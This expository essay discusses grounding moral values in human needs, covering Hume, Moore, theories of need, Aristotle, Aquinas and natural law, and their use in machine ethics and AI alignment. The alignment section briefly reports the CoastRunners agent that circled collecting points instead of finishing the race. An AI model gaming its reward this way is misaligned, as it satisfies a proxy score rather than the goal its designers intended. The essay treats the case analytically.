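# Grounding moral values in what human beings need, and using those values in machine ethics

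## What it means to ground values in human requisites

Several traditions in moral philosophy hold that the most basic values come from what human beings need to live, act, live together or continue as a species. Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas argued this way, and so have recent philosophers who disagree with them about most other things. Some researchers in artificial intelligence have also taken up the idea. Anyone who builds a machine that makes decisions has to choose its goals, and what everyone needs can seem a safer choice than what some people happen to want.

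A newborn baby is the clearest case. Without milk and warmth, a newborn soon dies, and a doctor could establish this without holding any moral opinion. Yet someone who learns it while standing beside a hungry newborn with a bottle seems to have learned a reason to feed the baby. Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher who wrote about duties to future generations, made the newborn his model of responsibility because he thought that anyone who looks can see the baby's claim on them. *Responsibility to Others in the Future* (2021), a study of Jonas's ethics, objects that some people may look at a newborn and feel no responsibility, so the intuition cannot support a universal conclusion. A person who feels nothing may be missing a reason that is there, as a colour-blind person misses a colour, but Jonas would have to show this without relying on the same intuition.

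Everyday claims about need can likewise both state a fact and seem to give a reason to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* gives the example of John, who has a migraine and needs a painkiller. Whether he needs one is a matter of fact, and that fact seems to be a reason to give him one. An arsonist may need a match, but nobody has a reason to supply it. The difference depends largely on what the needed thing is for. The arsonist has a goal need, something a person must have only because of an aim they have adopted. John has a welfare need, something a person must have to avoid serious harm, whatever they want.

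### Requisites for what?

A requisite is something without which a person cannot live, act or flourish, or without which a group cannot continue. These four purposes produce different lists of requisites. To ground a value in requisites is to explain why something is valuable by pointing to a more fundamental fact, namely that a person or group needs something for one of these purposes.

Water, food, air and shelter from the cold are requisites for an individual's survival, and infants also need someone to care for them. The list is short, and hardly anyone disputes it.

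Acting requires more than surviving does. A patient whom doctors keep sedated for years, with a feeding tube and a ventilator, has everything survival requires but cannot act. To act for any purpose, a person has to be conscious, have some control over their own body, and be at least partly free from other people's coercion.

Flourishing means living well as a human being over a whole life, which is more than surviving or feeling pleased. Aristotle thought that nobody would choose to live without friends, even with every other good. If he was right, friendship is a requisite for flourishing, though people can survive and make free choices without it.

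Reproduction is a requisite for the continuation of a species, but not for any particular member of it. No individual has to have children to survive or to act, and many people flourish without any, but a species in which nobody reproduced would end within a lifetime. Hou and Green (2023) make the same point about the five values for AI that they draw from the conditions of human existence in *Foundational Moral Values for AI Alignment*. They note that some people may die in war to protect others, and that not everyone has to reproduce. The example of death in war shows that what a group requires can directly conflict with what one of its members requires.

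A writer can easily shift from one purpose to another in the middle of an argument. Everyone agrees that people need water to survive, but this doesn't establish that they need music to live well, which is a much harder question. Similarly, humanity's need for children doesn't imply that any particular person ought to have them.

### The is-ought gap and the open question

Most arguments from requisites have the same form: human beings cannot have Y without X; Y is good, or ought to exist; therefore there is reason to secure X. The claim that Y depends on X is usually a matter of science or common knowledge. The claim that Y is good is harder to justify, even when it is clear what Y is, for reasons set out in two old arguments.

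The is-ought gap goes back to a remark by Hume in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a section of the *Treatise of Human Nature* that appeared in 1740. In every system of morality he had met, the author began by reasoning about God or human affairs with "is" and "is not", then switched without notice to "ought" and "ought not". Hume wanted to know "how this new relation can be a deduction from others". Philosophers now usually take the point to be that no statement of what ought to be follows by logic alone from statements of what is. For example, "This baby will die without milk" does not entail "someone ought to feed this baby". The conclusion does follow if one adds that nobody should let a baby die whom they could easily feed, but that premise is itself an "ought" and needs its own defense. Hume's own view was that morality rests on feeling. He argued that a sapling that grows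 up and kills its parent tree stands in the same relation to the tree as a murderous child to a parent, yet nobody finds the sapling guilty. He located the vice of murder in the disapproval people feel when they consider it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume’s Moral Philosophy* records that scholars still dispute what he meant by such claims.

In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the opening chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), Moore argued that "good" cannot be defined. If someone defines it as "what we desire to desire", one can still sensibly ask whether it is good to desire to desire a certain thing. Moore thought that if the definition were correct, this question would be as pointless as asking whether pleasure is pleasant. He held that the question stays open whatever definition anyone offers, and concluded that "good" stands for a simple quality, as "yellow" does. Physicists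 can say which vibrations of light go with yellow, but people do not mean those vibrations by the word. Moore called confusing "good" with some other quality in this way the naturalistic fallacy, and accused Herbert Spencer, among others, of it. Spencer had tried to prove that increase of pleasure goes together with increase of life. Moore replied that this was useless to ethics unless "good" meant something different from both, and that Spencer might as well prove an orange yellow "by shewing that it is always wrapped up in paper". The same reply can be made to any argument from requisites, since one can sensibly ask whether what keeps humanity in existence is good, even if nearly everyone answers yes.

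Hume's challenge concerns inference and Moore's concerns meaning, so an argument can answer one without answering the other. Neither challenge is conclusive. Moral naturalists, who take moral facts to be natural facts (*Moral Naturalism*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2006), have a standard answer to Moore, which is that two terms can name one property without having the same meaning. For example, people could sensibly ask whether water was H₂O before they knew that it was. Sturgeon's *Ethical naturalism* (2006) gives such an answer and adds that the step from "is" to "ought" meets no unique logical barrier, since inquirers take comparable steps elsewhere. No set of laboratory readings, for instance, logically entails that electrons exist. Moore's argument has met a century of objections, but McPherson's *Open question argument* (2015) reports that some philosophers still defend its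 core, arguing that naturalists have difficulty explaining the role of ethical concepts when people deliberate about what to do.

That remaining difficulty is serious for anyone who argues from requisites. Even if goodness is identical to some fact about human life, a defender of that view still has to give a reason for believing it and explain why the fact should matter to someone making a decision. Two questions to ask of any such argument are where the "ought" comes in and why the end it proposes is good as well as achievable.

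### Where requisites enter moral theories

Virtue ethicists put character first, judging conduct by what an honest, brave or just person is like. In the version that descends from Aristotle, the virtues are traits that human beings need to flourish. Moosavi, in *Neo-Aristotelian naturalism as ethical naturalism*, describes the modern form of this view as an attempt to explain morality in terms of human nature.

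Consequentialists judge acts by their results. Under act utilitarianism, the best-known variety, an act is right if no alternative would produce more total happiness, counting every creature that can feel. A consequentialist can value water and shelter as means, because thirst and cold make people miserable, or as part of the well-being they want to increase.

Contractualists hold that the right principles are those that people could agree to live under, or that nobody could reasonably reject. The political philosopher John Rawls asked readers to imagine choosing principles of justice from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own status, wealth, abilities, gender or race. People choosing this way have good reason to secure whatever they would need in any position.

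Surveys of the field often list deontology where this report lists contractualism. Deontologists hold that some norms permit or forbid acts regardless of the results, and contractualism is one account of where such norms come from. A few philosophers start from need instead. Gillian Brock and Soran Reader, for instance, present an ethics of needs as more basic than consequentialist, deontological and virtue theories.

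Two other arguments from requisites do not belong to any single one of the three traditions. Natural lawyers, who draw chiefly on Aquinas, begin with goods towards which human nature inclines people, such as life, the raising of children, society and knowledge. Like virtue ethicists, they accept Aristotle's picture of human nature, but they derive from it precepts about what to do and what to avoid. Playford (2021) argues in *Non-Natural Natural Law* that an Aristotelian can accept a non-natural account of the good and so need not worry about Moore's open question. Whether that helps depends on how much human nature is still supposed to explain about value if the good is something over and above it.

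Alan Gewirth, a twentieth-century American philosopher, began with action. Anyone who acts for a purpose needs freedom and a measure of well-being. Gewirth argued that such a person must claim rights to both, and grant the same rights to every other agent, or contradict themselves. He concluded that every agent must respect others' freedom and well-being as well as its own, which he called the Principle of Generic Consistency. His argument resembles contractualism but doesn't rely on an agreement, real or imagined. It also doesn't rely on a view of the good life or a sum of happiness. If the argument works, the "ought" comes from what agents are already committed to when they act.

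### Machine ethics and AI alignment

Machine ethics and AI alignment have both carried these questions into computer science, and people often use the two names interchangeably. *Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?* (Vishwanath and Slavkovik, 2025) separates them by aim. Machine ethics studies how to make artificial systems act in morally acceptable ways by giving them moral principles or dispositions, usually drawn from a moral theory. For example, one researcher expressed Kant's ethics in a formal logic of obligation that a program could use. AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, or in keeping with values that people share. Its best-known technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers from a chat model and developers turn those comparisons into rewards for training.

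The fields also differ in where they look for values. According to Vishwanath and Slavkovik, machine ethicists draw mostly on moral philosophy and inherit its disagreements. Alignment researchers try to avoid those disagreements by seeking consensus, but then have to decide whose views to count and what to do when the views change. The boundary between the fields is loose, and the developers of Delphi, a model that predicts the moral judgments of people in the United States, worked in both.

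Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes the technical question of how to give a system values that it reliably acts on from the normative question of which values to give it. In one technical failure, researchers trained an agent to maximise its score in the racing game CoastRunners, and it went in circles collecting points without ever finishing the race. Nobody had a moral disagreement about what the agent should do, but the score was a poor stand-in for winning. A system can also fail on the normative question, by doing exactly what its designers wanted when they wanted the wrong thing.

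Gabriel doubts that engineers can solve the technical problem and simply load the values afterwards. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. This fits consequentialism, which also tells agents to maximise something, better than it fits a theory of rights. Requisites raise a similar difficulty because most of them involve a threshold. People need enough water, and a surplus for one person does not make up for another's thirst. A designer who encodes "everyone has enough" as a total for the system to maximise has changed the value.

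Designers also cannot avoid the normative question by letting a system learn its values from human behaviour. They would still have to choose whose behaviour to use. People can also be mistaken, so what they do or believe does not determine what anyone ought to do. Gabriel is applying the distinction between facts and values to training data, and the point holds however much data there is.

### Target and ground

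An alignment target is what an AI system is meant to align with. Gabriel's candidates include a person's instructions, intentions, preferences and interests, and moral values. The ground of a design is the reason its designers give for choosing that target. The target and the ground are easy to confuse when the word "values" is used for both.

A developer might use the rule "do not lie" in training a language model, and the target would be the same whichever moral theory justified the rule. A virtue ethicist could defend it by saying that people need honesty to live well together, a consequentialist by pointing to the harm that lies do, and a contractualist by saying that nobody would agree to a principle that let others deceive them.

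One ground can also lead to different targets. Two developers might agree that everything of value depends on human survival, but one might conclude that a system should always follow human instructions, and the other that it should refuse instructions that put many lives at risk. Hou and Green acknowledge a gap between ground and target in their own proposal. They say it is hard to judge a model's answer against something as abstract as survival, so developers first have to work out more specific principles.

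Evidence that a model has learned a value is poor evidence for the argument that justifies the value, and vice versa. If a model answers honestly in many tests, its developers have some reason to think that training made it honest, but no new reason to think that honesty matters because societies cannot last without it. Even if that argument about societies is unsound, honesty might still be worth training for.

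## What it is to need something

Brian Barry, a British political philosopher, argued in 1965 that "A needs X" is always short for "A needs X in order to Y". An arsonist needs a match in order to start a fire, and John needs a painkiller in order to get rid of a migraine. Whether the need matters depends only on Y, because X is just a means to it. Barry accepted that in some core cases the context makes the end fairly clear, and that it is usually something like health, but he held that need is "still derivative" even then (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). If Barry is right, a moral theory should ask which ends are worth pursuing before it turns to needs.

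Some claims of need sound complete without stating an end. If someone says that Mary needs a hat, it makes sense to ask what for, and the answer might be that she will get sunburnt without one. It would be bizarre to ask the same question about a baby that needs its nappy changed. This doesn't refute Barry, because an end can be too obvious to mention and still be the reason for acting.

David Wiggins, an English philosopher, gave a better reply in the essay "Claims of Need" (1987). He agreed that people often use "need" for whatever would serve some purpose, and that almost any purpose can count. But when they say that a starving person needs food, the meaning of the word fixes the purpose, which is to keep the person from harm. Wiggins called the arsonist's kind of need instrumental and the starving person's absolute, which is roughly the distinction between goal needs and welfare needs.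 Pölzler (2021), in *Basic needs in normative contexts*, gives the example of someone on hunger strike, who doesn't have the goal of eating but still needs food.

It is doubtful that "need" has two senses in English. Fletcher, in *Needing and Necessity*, compares "Hillary needs water" with "Hillary needs 2,383 delegates to win the nomination" and argues that "needs" works like "must" in both. It means that something has to be true given some standard, which the context supplies. Shaw (2023), in *The Necessity of 'Need'*, accepts that the word has one meaning but finds a difference in grammar. An evil king who orders Tom's death can say that Tom "needs to be executed", but not that Tom "has a need to be executed". Similarly, noise may need to stay below 80 decibels without having needs. When we say that someone has a need, we typically mean that their own welfare requires something, so Wiggins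 was close to the truth even if the word isn't ambiguous.

Barry could still answer that needs matter only because meeting them avoids harm, and this seems correct. But Wiggins's reply rules out treating the end as an open choice. Anyone who grants that a person has a welfare need has already granted that going without would be bad for that person. They can still ask why this should matter to anyone else, and the meaning of "need" can't settle that question.

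### Wiggins's definition and three test cases

Wiggins also tried to define need exactly. On his definition, a person needs something if there is some later time such that they have it in every realistic future in which they are unharmed at that time, and there is at least one such future. A future is not realistic if it breaks the laws of nature or is out of reach technologically, economically or politically. Social norms also limit which futures count. For example, people need money to buy shoes partly because stealing them is unacceptable. Wiggins wanted these limits because he was mainly interested in needs that could support political claims.

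In *To Have a Need*, Colton (2023) tests the definition on a series of cases. In one, a bomb will explode tomorrow unless the person in danger turns a key by noon, but the key is too far away to reach in time. The person surely needs to turn the key. The definition gives this result only if a future in which they somehow turn it counts as realistic. But a future in which the bomb malfunctions is at least as realistic, and in that future the person is safe without turning the key. Since there are safe futures in which the person doesn't turn the key, the definition implies that they don't need to turn it.

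Another case concerns a traveller who wakes up stranded in the desert at sunset, wearing shorts and a T-shirt. The night will be dangerously cold. A large fire, warm clothes or a dune buggy would each save them. None of the three is present in every future in which they are safe, so by Wiggins's definition they need none of them. They need only something more general, such as "something that will keep them warm or take them to safety". A defender of Wiggins could accept this and say that the fire and the clothes are different ways of meeting one need. But if there were no fire, anyone who withheld a coat from the traveller because a fire would also work would have misunderstood the situation.

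The definition also counts things as needs that nobody needs. Someone with a painful but worthwhile dental appointment tomorrow is unharmed tomorrow only if they skip it, so by this definition they need to skip it. Anything that is true in every possible future also counts as a need. Fletcher's account similarly implies that "Hillary needs 2+2=4" is true, which Fletcher accepts, calling it merely a strange thing to say. Colton's objection is harder to dismiss, because meeting a need should leave a person better off in some way than not meeting it, and no one is better off because 2+2=4.

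### Needs as what would make a difference

Colton therefore drops the survey of possible futures and compares just two. Suppose that the thing in question happens, then suppose that it doesn't, and keep the past and the laws of nature as they are. A person needs it if, without it, their life from now on would meet two conditions:

1. for some stretch of time, it would be unsatisfactory and worse than it would have been with the thing;
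2. it would be worse in total.

The person in the bomb case now correctly counts as needing to turn the key, because they would live if they turned it and the bomb would go off if they didn't. Nothing in the actual situation is going to make it malfunction. The stranded traveller needs the fire, the clothes and the buggy, since there is nothing else around and any one of them would make the difference. The dental patient doesn't need to skip the appointment, because skipping it would make their life worse overall. An airline passenger who takes a generous payment to wait for a later flight doesn't need to refuse it, because the money makes up for a tedious afternoon. Luxuries on a good day fail the first condition, since life would be satisfactory without them.

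Some results of Colton's account are less intuitive. It implies that someone who needs a hammer and a nail to mend a chair does not need a nail if no hammer is available, because the nail alone would be useless. Colton defends this with the case of a passenger in a failing plane that carries no parachutes, who needs to put on a parachute and jump but does not need to jump.

Colton extends the account to cover risk by replacing the quality of a person's life with its expected quality, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their chances. If a bomb has a 70% chance of going off soon because of random atomic decay, people need to stay away from it, even though someone who went near might be fine. Suppose a day is worth 8 if the person escapes the blast and 1 if they do not, and 5 is satisfactory. Going near the bomb has an expected value of 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 1 = 3.1, which is below the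 satisfactory level, while staying away has a value of 8. For a need that concerns a future event, it must be highly probable now that the same kind of comparison will hold when the time comes. A guest can therefore start to need to attend a friend's wedding as the wedding becomes likely, and stop needing to if the couple cancel.

These are the real chances, whatever the person believes about them. Someone who drinks one of two cups of water and then learns that one of them contained poison will think they need an antidote. If they drank the harmless cup, Colton holds that they have no welfare need for it, only a goal need that comes from wanting better odds. This result is worth accepting if needs are to be matters of fact that people can get wrong. McLeod (2011), in *Knowledge of Need*, similarly argues that needs are more like medical conditions than feelings. A patient whose medicine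 causes thirst may feel thirsty without needing a drink, and a patient with a stomach injury may feel thirsty but need to avoid drinking.

Needs can be matters of fact in this sense and still involve values. Colton's definition relies on a measure of how well a life is going and on a level that counts as satisfactory, neither of which comes from biology. McLeod separates the needs a person must meet to stay alive from those they must meet to avoid lesser harms. McLeod holds that knowing someone needs food to live is not in itself moral knowledge, but knowing what would harm them seems to be knowledge of value. If so, a theory that grounds values in survival needs can start from plain facts, while one that uses a richer notion of harm already includes some judgments about what is good for people.

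### Lists and thresholds

Several philosophers have tried to say which needs matter morally, and they draw the line in different places.

| | Without the thing, a person would... | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Harry Frankfurt (1984) | suffer harm that they could not avoid by giving up a desire | a sick person's medicine; what an addict craves |
| David Braybrooke (1987) | be unable to act as a citizen, parent, householder and worker | food, rest, companionship, education, sexual activity, recreation, freedom from harassment |
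| Len Doyal and Ian Gough (1991) | be seriously impaired in taking part in any form of social life | physical health and autonomy |
| David Miller (1999, 2007) | be unable to live a minimally decent life in their own society | food everywhere; literacy in technologically advanced societies |

On Frankfurt's test, a need has no special claim on anyone if it comes only from a desire the person could drop. An addict's need for a drug passes the test, because the addict cannot just stop wanting it. On Colton's definition, the same addict needs a dose only if it would make the rest of their life better in total, which it often would not. Braybrooke's four roles make the list of needs longer and easier to dispute, since one role is being a parent and many people never become parents. He answers that people need whatever gives them a genuine choice to take on the role.

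Doyal and Gough wanted a standard that would apply in every culture. Gough explains in *Lists and thresholds* that they hold that people suffer serious harm when something leaves them fundamentally unable to pursue their own idea of a good life. To pursue anything at all, people need a working body and the mental competence to deliberate and choose, which they call autonomy at its most basic. How much autonomy someone has depends on their cognitive and emotional capacities, how well they understand their culture and its expectations, and their opportunities to do things that matter socially. Researchers can measure what Doyal and Gough call intermediate needs, which sit below the two basic ones and include clean water, protective housing, security in childhood and appropriate education.

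Each of these thresholds has to fit cases in which people are doing well. Fletcher imagines Felipe, who is flourishing when he contracts an illness. Without a transplant he will enjoy life much less, with long periods of moderate pain, but he will not die or lose his capacity to act. He seems right to say that he needs a transplant, but a threshold at survival or basic agency implies that he is wrong. Colton puts the threshold for ordinary talk of needs higher, at roughly the point where a life is going well. Colton notes that people ask about a friend's unmet needs when they hear that the friend is not quite doing well, but not when they hear that things are fine. This higher threshold would probably count Felipe's transplant as a need. But a high threshold is a problem for anyone who wants needs to support strong claims on other people, because it counts many moderate disappointments as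 unmet needs.

### Needs and their satisfiers

A common objection is that needs vary too much to support any universal value. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of Bedouin who say they need camels and good copies of the Koran, while young New Yorkers say they need fast internet access and reliable trains. The usual reply distinguishes a need from its satisfiers, the particular things that meet it. Everyone needs protection from environmental hazards, but sensible precautions for Inuit differ from those for people living where mosquitoes carry disease. Even within the same town, some people meet a need for recreation by listening to music, and others only by walking in the mountains.

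Braybrooke adds that some supposed needs depend on a project that only some people have. A climber needs rope, but it doesn't follow that people in general do. He contrasts these with "course-of-life" needs, which people typically have at some time in their lives whatever their projects are.

With these distinctions, a defender of universal needs can explain much of the variation. But Soper, in *A Theory of Human Need*, a review of Doyal and Gough's book of the same name, argues that relativists rarely deny that everyone needs to avoid serious physical or mental harm. They object to specific claims about what this involves or what would guarantee it. A more abstract list of needs is easier for them to accept but less useful for making policy. Doyal and Gough try to be more specific by identifying "universal satisfier characteristics", properties that satisfiers must have in any culture to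 meet a need. Cuisines vary, for example, but each has to provide adequate nutrition. This is convincing for food and shelter, where doctors and engineers can test the result, but harder to apply to autonomy. Gough argues that severe depression has common disabling symptoms across very different cultures, including hopelessness and lack of energy. If so, there is a shared idea of what it is to lack autonomy, though not yet of how much autonomy is enough.

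The distinction also has a limit, as the desert case shows. Clothes are only one satisfier of the need for warmth, but if nothing else can keep the traveller warm, he or she needs the clothes. Someone who has to act on a need nearly always has to provide a particular satisfier.

### Whether a need obliges anyone

Soran Reader and Gillian Brock, who want to build ethics around needs, point out that "because she needed it" can be enough to justify helping someone. They also hold that talk of values, rules or virtues cannot replace the concept of need.

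Fletcher replies with a dilemma. If "she needed it" means that morality required someone to provide it, then the need cannot explain the requirement, because the two are the same. This reading also gets some cases wrong. An unconscious person dying of dehydration needs water even if no one can reach them and so no one has a duty to bring it. If "she needed it" instead means that she would come to harm without it, then the need can justify helping her, but so could citing the harm directly, and the concept of need adds nothing.

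The dilemma is a strong objection to the claim that need is irreducible, but needs keep most of their importance even if it succeeds. If needing water means coming to harm without it, any reason to prevent the harm is a reason to provide the water. Reducing need to harm may also leave out some needs if, as Fletcher suggests, being harmed means falling below one's current level of well-being. Someone who has lived with chronic pain for years needs treatment, but going without it would not take them below their current level. Colton's comparison covers this case, because treatment would make an unsatisfactory life less unsatisfactory.

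Even so, a further premise is needed to get from one person's need to another person's duty. In *Needs as Causes*, Shaw (2024) states that claims about basic needs can determine moral duties if people already have a duty, other things being equal, to prevent suffering and death. Reader added a different condition, that a need makes a moral demand only within a moral relationship. To cover rescues, she counted even a brief encounter between strangers as a relationship. But a rescuer owes help even to an unconscious stranger, and then the "encounter" is just being nearby. It seems simpler to say that an extreme need can oblige anyone who can meet it without much sacrifice.

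Doyal and Gough try to derive the duty to meet basic needs instead of assuming it. Every social group places duties on its members. A person can have a duty only if they are able to perform it, and nobody can perform duties without a certain level of health and autonomy. They argue that a group is therefore inconsistent if it imposes duties on people without ensuring that their basic needs are met. The premises are plausible, but the conclusion is too strong, because a group could also avoid the inconsistency by excusing hungry people from duties they cannot perform and leaving them hungry. The argument also doesn't cover newborns, who have urgent needs but no duties.

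If unmet basic needs do provide reasons by themselves, the strength of those reasons is still unsettled. Pölzler distinguishes a strong priority, on which a state must meet everyone's basic needs before it does anything else, from a weak one, on which basic needs count for more than other considerations but can sometimes be outweighed. The strong version would require a state to spend without limit on a single patient with a rare and very expensive condition, and Pölzler finds the weak version more plausible in many contexts.

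### What ordinary speakers mean by basic needs

Wiggins, Colton and Fletcher all rely on what people would naturally say about needs. Pölzler thinks researchers should test such intuitions, and has done so with Tomabechi and Hannikainen in three studies of the phrase "basic needs". The studies were preregistered, meaning the team recorded their plans in advance.

The 149 respondents in Study 1 were English speakers living in the United States or Britain. They read thirteen short cases about a person and an unnamed thing, X. Each case lacked one feature that philosophers have attributed to basic needs. In one, for example, going without X did the person no serious harm. Respondents rated, on a seven-point scale, how far they agreed that it could still be appropriate to say the person had a basic need for X. If they disagreed, the researchers took them to regard the missing feature as essential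 to basic needs, or at least characteristic of them. The 314 respondents in Study 2 chose between pairs of opposite statements. In half of the design, the statements were about what basic needs are actually like, and in the other half, shown here, they were about what basic needs must or could be like.

| Basic needs... | Study 1: mean, from −3 (reject) to +3 (endorse) | Study 2: share endorsing |
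|---|---|---|
| help people flourish | +0.31 | 54% |
| prevent serious harm | −0.13 | 43% |
| help people survive | below zero | 73% |
| are the same across cultures | −1.54 | 12% |
| do not depend on what the person believes | −0.34 | 17% |
| give others an obligation | −1.28 | 54% |
| are something people can be wrong about | +0.68 | 90% |

Some of these results depend heavily on how the researchers asked. Respondents in Study 1 denied that basic needs must serve survival, but nearly three-quarters of those in Study 2 affirmed it. Respondents in Study 1 also denied that needs impose obligations, but opinion in Study 2 was about evenly split. The lean towards flourishing in Study 1 was small, and in a follow-up with 153 people the average was slightly below the midpoint. When 93 people explained basic needs in their own words in Study 3, they mentioned survival most often and flourishing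 second. The only strong and stable finding is that most people do not think basic needs have to be the same for everyone.

That finding is also the most open to the worry that respondents confused needs with satisfiers. Someone who agrees that "basic needs differ from one culture to the next" may be thinking of rice and bread. When the researchers asked people in Study 1 what they had been thinking of, most of those who answered named general things such as food, water and shelter. This eases the worry, but a person can think of food in general and still have different diets in mind when asked whether needs vary. The question in Study 1 was also easy to agree with, since a person can accept that it "could still be appropriate" to call something a basic need without believing that it is one.

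The studies bear most directly on Wiggins's claim that the meaning of the word "need" refers to harm. Respondents were divided over whether something must prevent serious harm to be a basic need, which counts somewhat against the claim, although "basic needs" is a narrower phrase than "needs". Perhaps no definition will fit the way people use the word. Pölzler and Hannikainen found that people classify typical basic needs faster than unusual ones, which suggests that they compare each case with familiar examples instead of applying a rule. If so, a precise definition like Colton's would be a proposal for using the word more carefully, and philosophers should judge it by its usefulness.

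What people say about obligation may also differ from how they act. In *Basic Needs Satisfaction as a Fundamental Distributive Principle*, Dohmen, Meyer and Walkowitz (2026) ran five experiments based on the dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide money with another who has no say. They found that concern for others' basic needs was a distinct motive in how people shared.

Neither usage nor generosity can establish what people need. Even if every respondent had said that vitamin D is not a basic need, children without it would still get rickets. The respondents seem to accept this, since 90% in Study 2 agreed that people could be mistaken about their own basic needs.

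## Basic goods in Aristotle and natural law

Theorists of need usually begin with harm and ask what people must have to avoid it. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle began with the best life a human being can lead. He noticed that people do most things for the sake of something else, and looked for an end they want only for itself. Nearly everyone called this end happiness, but some meant pleasure by the word and others wealth or honour. Aristotle admitted that calling happiness the chief good is a platitude until someone explains what happiness is. His explanation starts from the function of a human being (Book I, chapter 7).

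### The function argument

The argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. If a thing has a function, its good lies in performing that function well, as a flute-player's does in playing well.
2. Human beings have a function.
3. Their function is something that only they do.
4. Plants also feed and grow, and horses and oxen also perceive, but only human beings lead an active life guided by reason.
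5. To perform a function well is to perform it with the virtue, or excellence, that belongs to it.
6. So the human good is rational activity in accordance with virtue, over a complete life.

The fourth premise distinguishes three levels of life: nutritive, perceptive and rational. Human beings have all three and share the first two with other living things.

Aristotle supports the second premise mainly by asking whether human beings are likely to lack a function when carpenters, tanners, eyes, hands and feet all have one. They might lack one. Carpenters have a function because people want things made of wood, and eyes have one because of what they do for the body, but human beings don't exist to supply something others want and aren't organs of anything larger. The premise is easier to accept if a function is just a characteristic way of living, which wolves and spiders also have. Philippa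 Foot and Michael Thompson have built a modern virtue ethics on that idea.

The third premise is too broad, since only human beings cook, gamble and forge signatures. A defender can reply that these are all uses of reason, but then reason alone does not distinguish a good life from a skilled forger's, and the argument has to rely on the virtues for that. It does not show which traits are virtues, and Aristotle called it an outline to fill in later.

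The first premise, that a thing's good lies in its function, introduces value into the argument. Without it, one cannot get from what human beings characteristically do to what is good for them. A good burglar burgles well, but this may not be good for the burglar or for anyone else. Aristotle presents the premise as something people generally think and does not derive it from biology.

Aristotle's argument gives little support to grounding values in survival, because food and growth belong to the level of life he sets aside first. The good life requires food, since a starving person can't reason well for long, but it does not consist in being fed.

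### Aquinas's ordered inclinations

Thomas Aquinas, a thirteenth-century friar and theologian, kept the levels that Aristotle had set aside. In *Summa Theologiae*, he asks whether natural law, the part of morality that people can know by reason, contains one precept or many. The first precept is that people should do and seek good and avoid evil. All reasoning about action relies on this precept, much as all assertion relies on the principle that nobody can affirm and deny the same thing at once. But the precept does not specify which things are good.

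Aquinas uses natural inclinations to identify basic goods. He holds that reason naturally grasps whatever human beings are naturally inclined towards as a good to pursue, and its opposite as an evil to avoid. He then orders the inclinations by how widely other things share them.

| Human beings share the inclination with... | It is an inclination to... | Natural law therefore includes... |
|---|---|---|
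| all substances | stay in existence | whatever preserves human life or wards off threats to it |
| other animals | mate and raise young | the union of male and female, the education of children |
| nothing else in the list | know the truth about God, live in society | avoiding ignorance, not offending the people one lives with |

The rows resemble Aristotle's levels but do not match them exactly. Aristotle's lowest level begins with plants, whereas Aquinas starts with an inclination that even lifeless things have. Aquinas also puts reproduction in the middle, where Aristotle had perception.

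Aquinas considers the objection that bodily desires would then become part of morality. He accepts that they do, but only so far as reason regulates them.

The first row contains requisites for an individual's survival, and the second contains requisites for the continuation of the species. The third is mixed, since infants need other people to survive but nobody needs knowledge of God to survive. Woodward's definition of a basic good in *Technological Innovation and Natural Law* explains the mixture. He treats human nature as a set of capacities, and a basic good is either what a capacity aims at or what it requires in order to function. For example, the capacity to know aims at knowledge and requires food and sleep. Only goods of the second kind are requisites, but many of the goods that natural lawyers care about most are of the first kind.

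### Deriving the goods or grasping them

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural Law Tradition in Ethics* (2002) describes two readings of Aquinas's account of how people know that these things are good. On the first, people can derive the goods from facts about human nature. For example, one might argue that knowledge is good for human beings because they have a natural capacity for it, and whatever completes a thing's natural capacities is good for that thing.

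The second premise connects facts to values, and biologists couldn't establish it by observation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Hume's argument shows only that natural lawyers need to explain such "bridge truths". Oderberg (2020), in *The Metaphysical Foundations of Natural Law*, regards metaphysics as a necessary foundation for ethics, so a philosopher who agrees would look for the explanation there. Someone who derives goods from nature has to say which developments of our natural capacities count, without first deciding which ones are good. People have a natural capacity to deceive one another, for example, and developing it fully doesn't seem to complete them. Relying on metaphysics also raises a difficulty about who could know the result, because Aquinas thought that everyone knows the basic principles of natural law, but few people have studied metaphysics.

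The American philosopher Germain Grisez and the Australian legal philosopher John Finnis defend the other reading, on which practical reason, or reasoning about what to do, grasps the goods directly. In *The First Principle of Practical Reason*, Grisez (1965) argues that Aquinas never meant people to deduce their duties by comparing actions with human nature. For example, a child who keeps asking why the moon changes shape feels curious and enjoys getting an answer. These psychological facts don't establish what anyone should do. But the child also comes to see finding things out as worth doing, which gives her a reason to ask questions. On Grisez's account, her curiosity gave her the experience she needed to understand this, but she did not infer it from the fact that she was curious.

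Grisez, Boyle and Finnis (1987), in *Practical Principles, Moral Truth, and Ultimate Ends*, call such principles self-evident. They mean that no further premise supports the principles, and they deny that people could know them without experience. To find the basic goods, they suggest asking "Why are you doing that?" until the reasons run out. Someone who enters a contest to win a prize can give a further reason for wanting the prize, but someone who goes to the doctor to get well usually can't give one for wanting health, and doesn't need one.

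This approach avoids the is-ought gap because it doesn't infer what is good from facts. Grisez accepts Hume's point and applies it to facts about God's will as well as human nature. But the approach leaves no way to prove that a thing is good to someone who fails to see it, which was also Jonas's difficulty with the newborn. Grisez and colleagues instead offer two indirect defenses. They point out that anthropologists find people in every culture trying to stay alive, pass on knowledge and live in harmony with one another. They also claim that anyone who argues that truth is merely useful already assumes that knowing the truth is good in itself. The second defense is weak, since a person can argue for a conclusion to change a policy or win a debate.

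People also have natural inclinations toward things that natural lawyers don't want on the list of basic goods. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that people seem to pursue power and prestige at least as naturally as beauty or theoretical knowledge. Grisez and colleagues class winning and wealth as merely instrumental, and they could class power the same way. But some people seem to want power for its own sake, and if asked why they pursue it, they would have no further reason to give. Excluding power therefore requires a view of what fulfils human beings, which the first reading is meant to supply.

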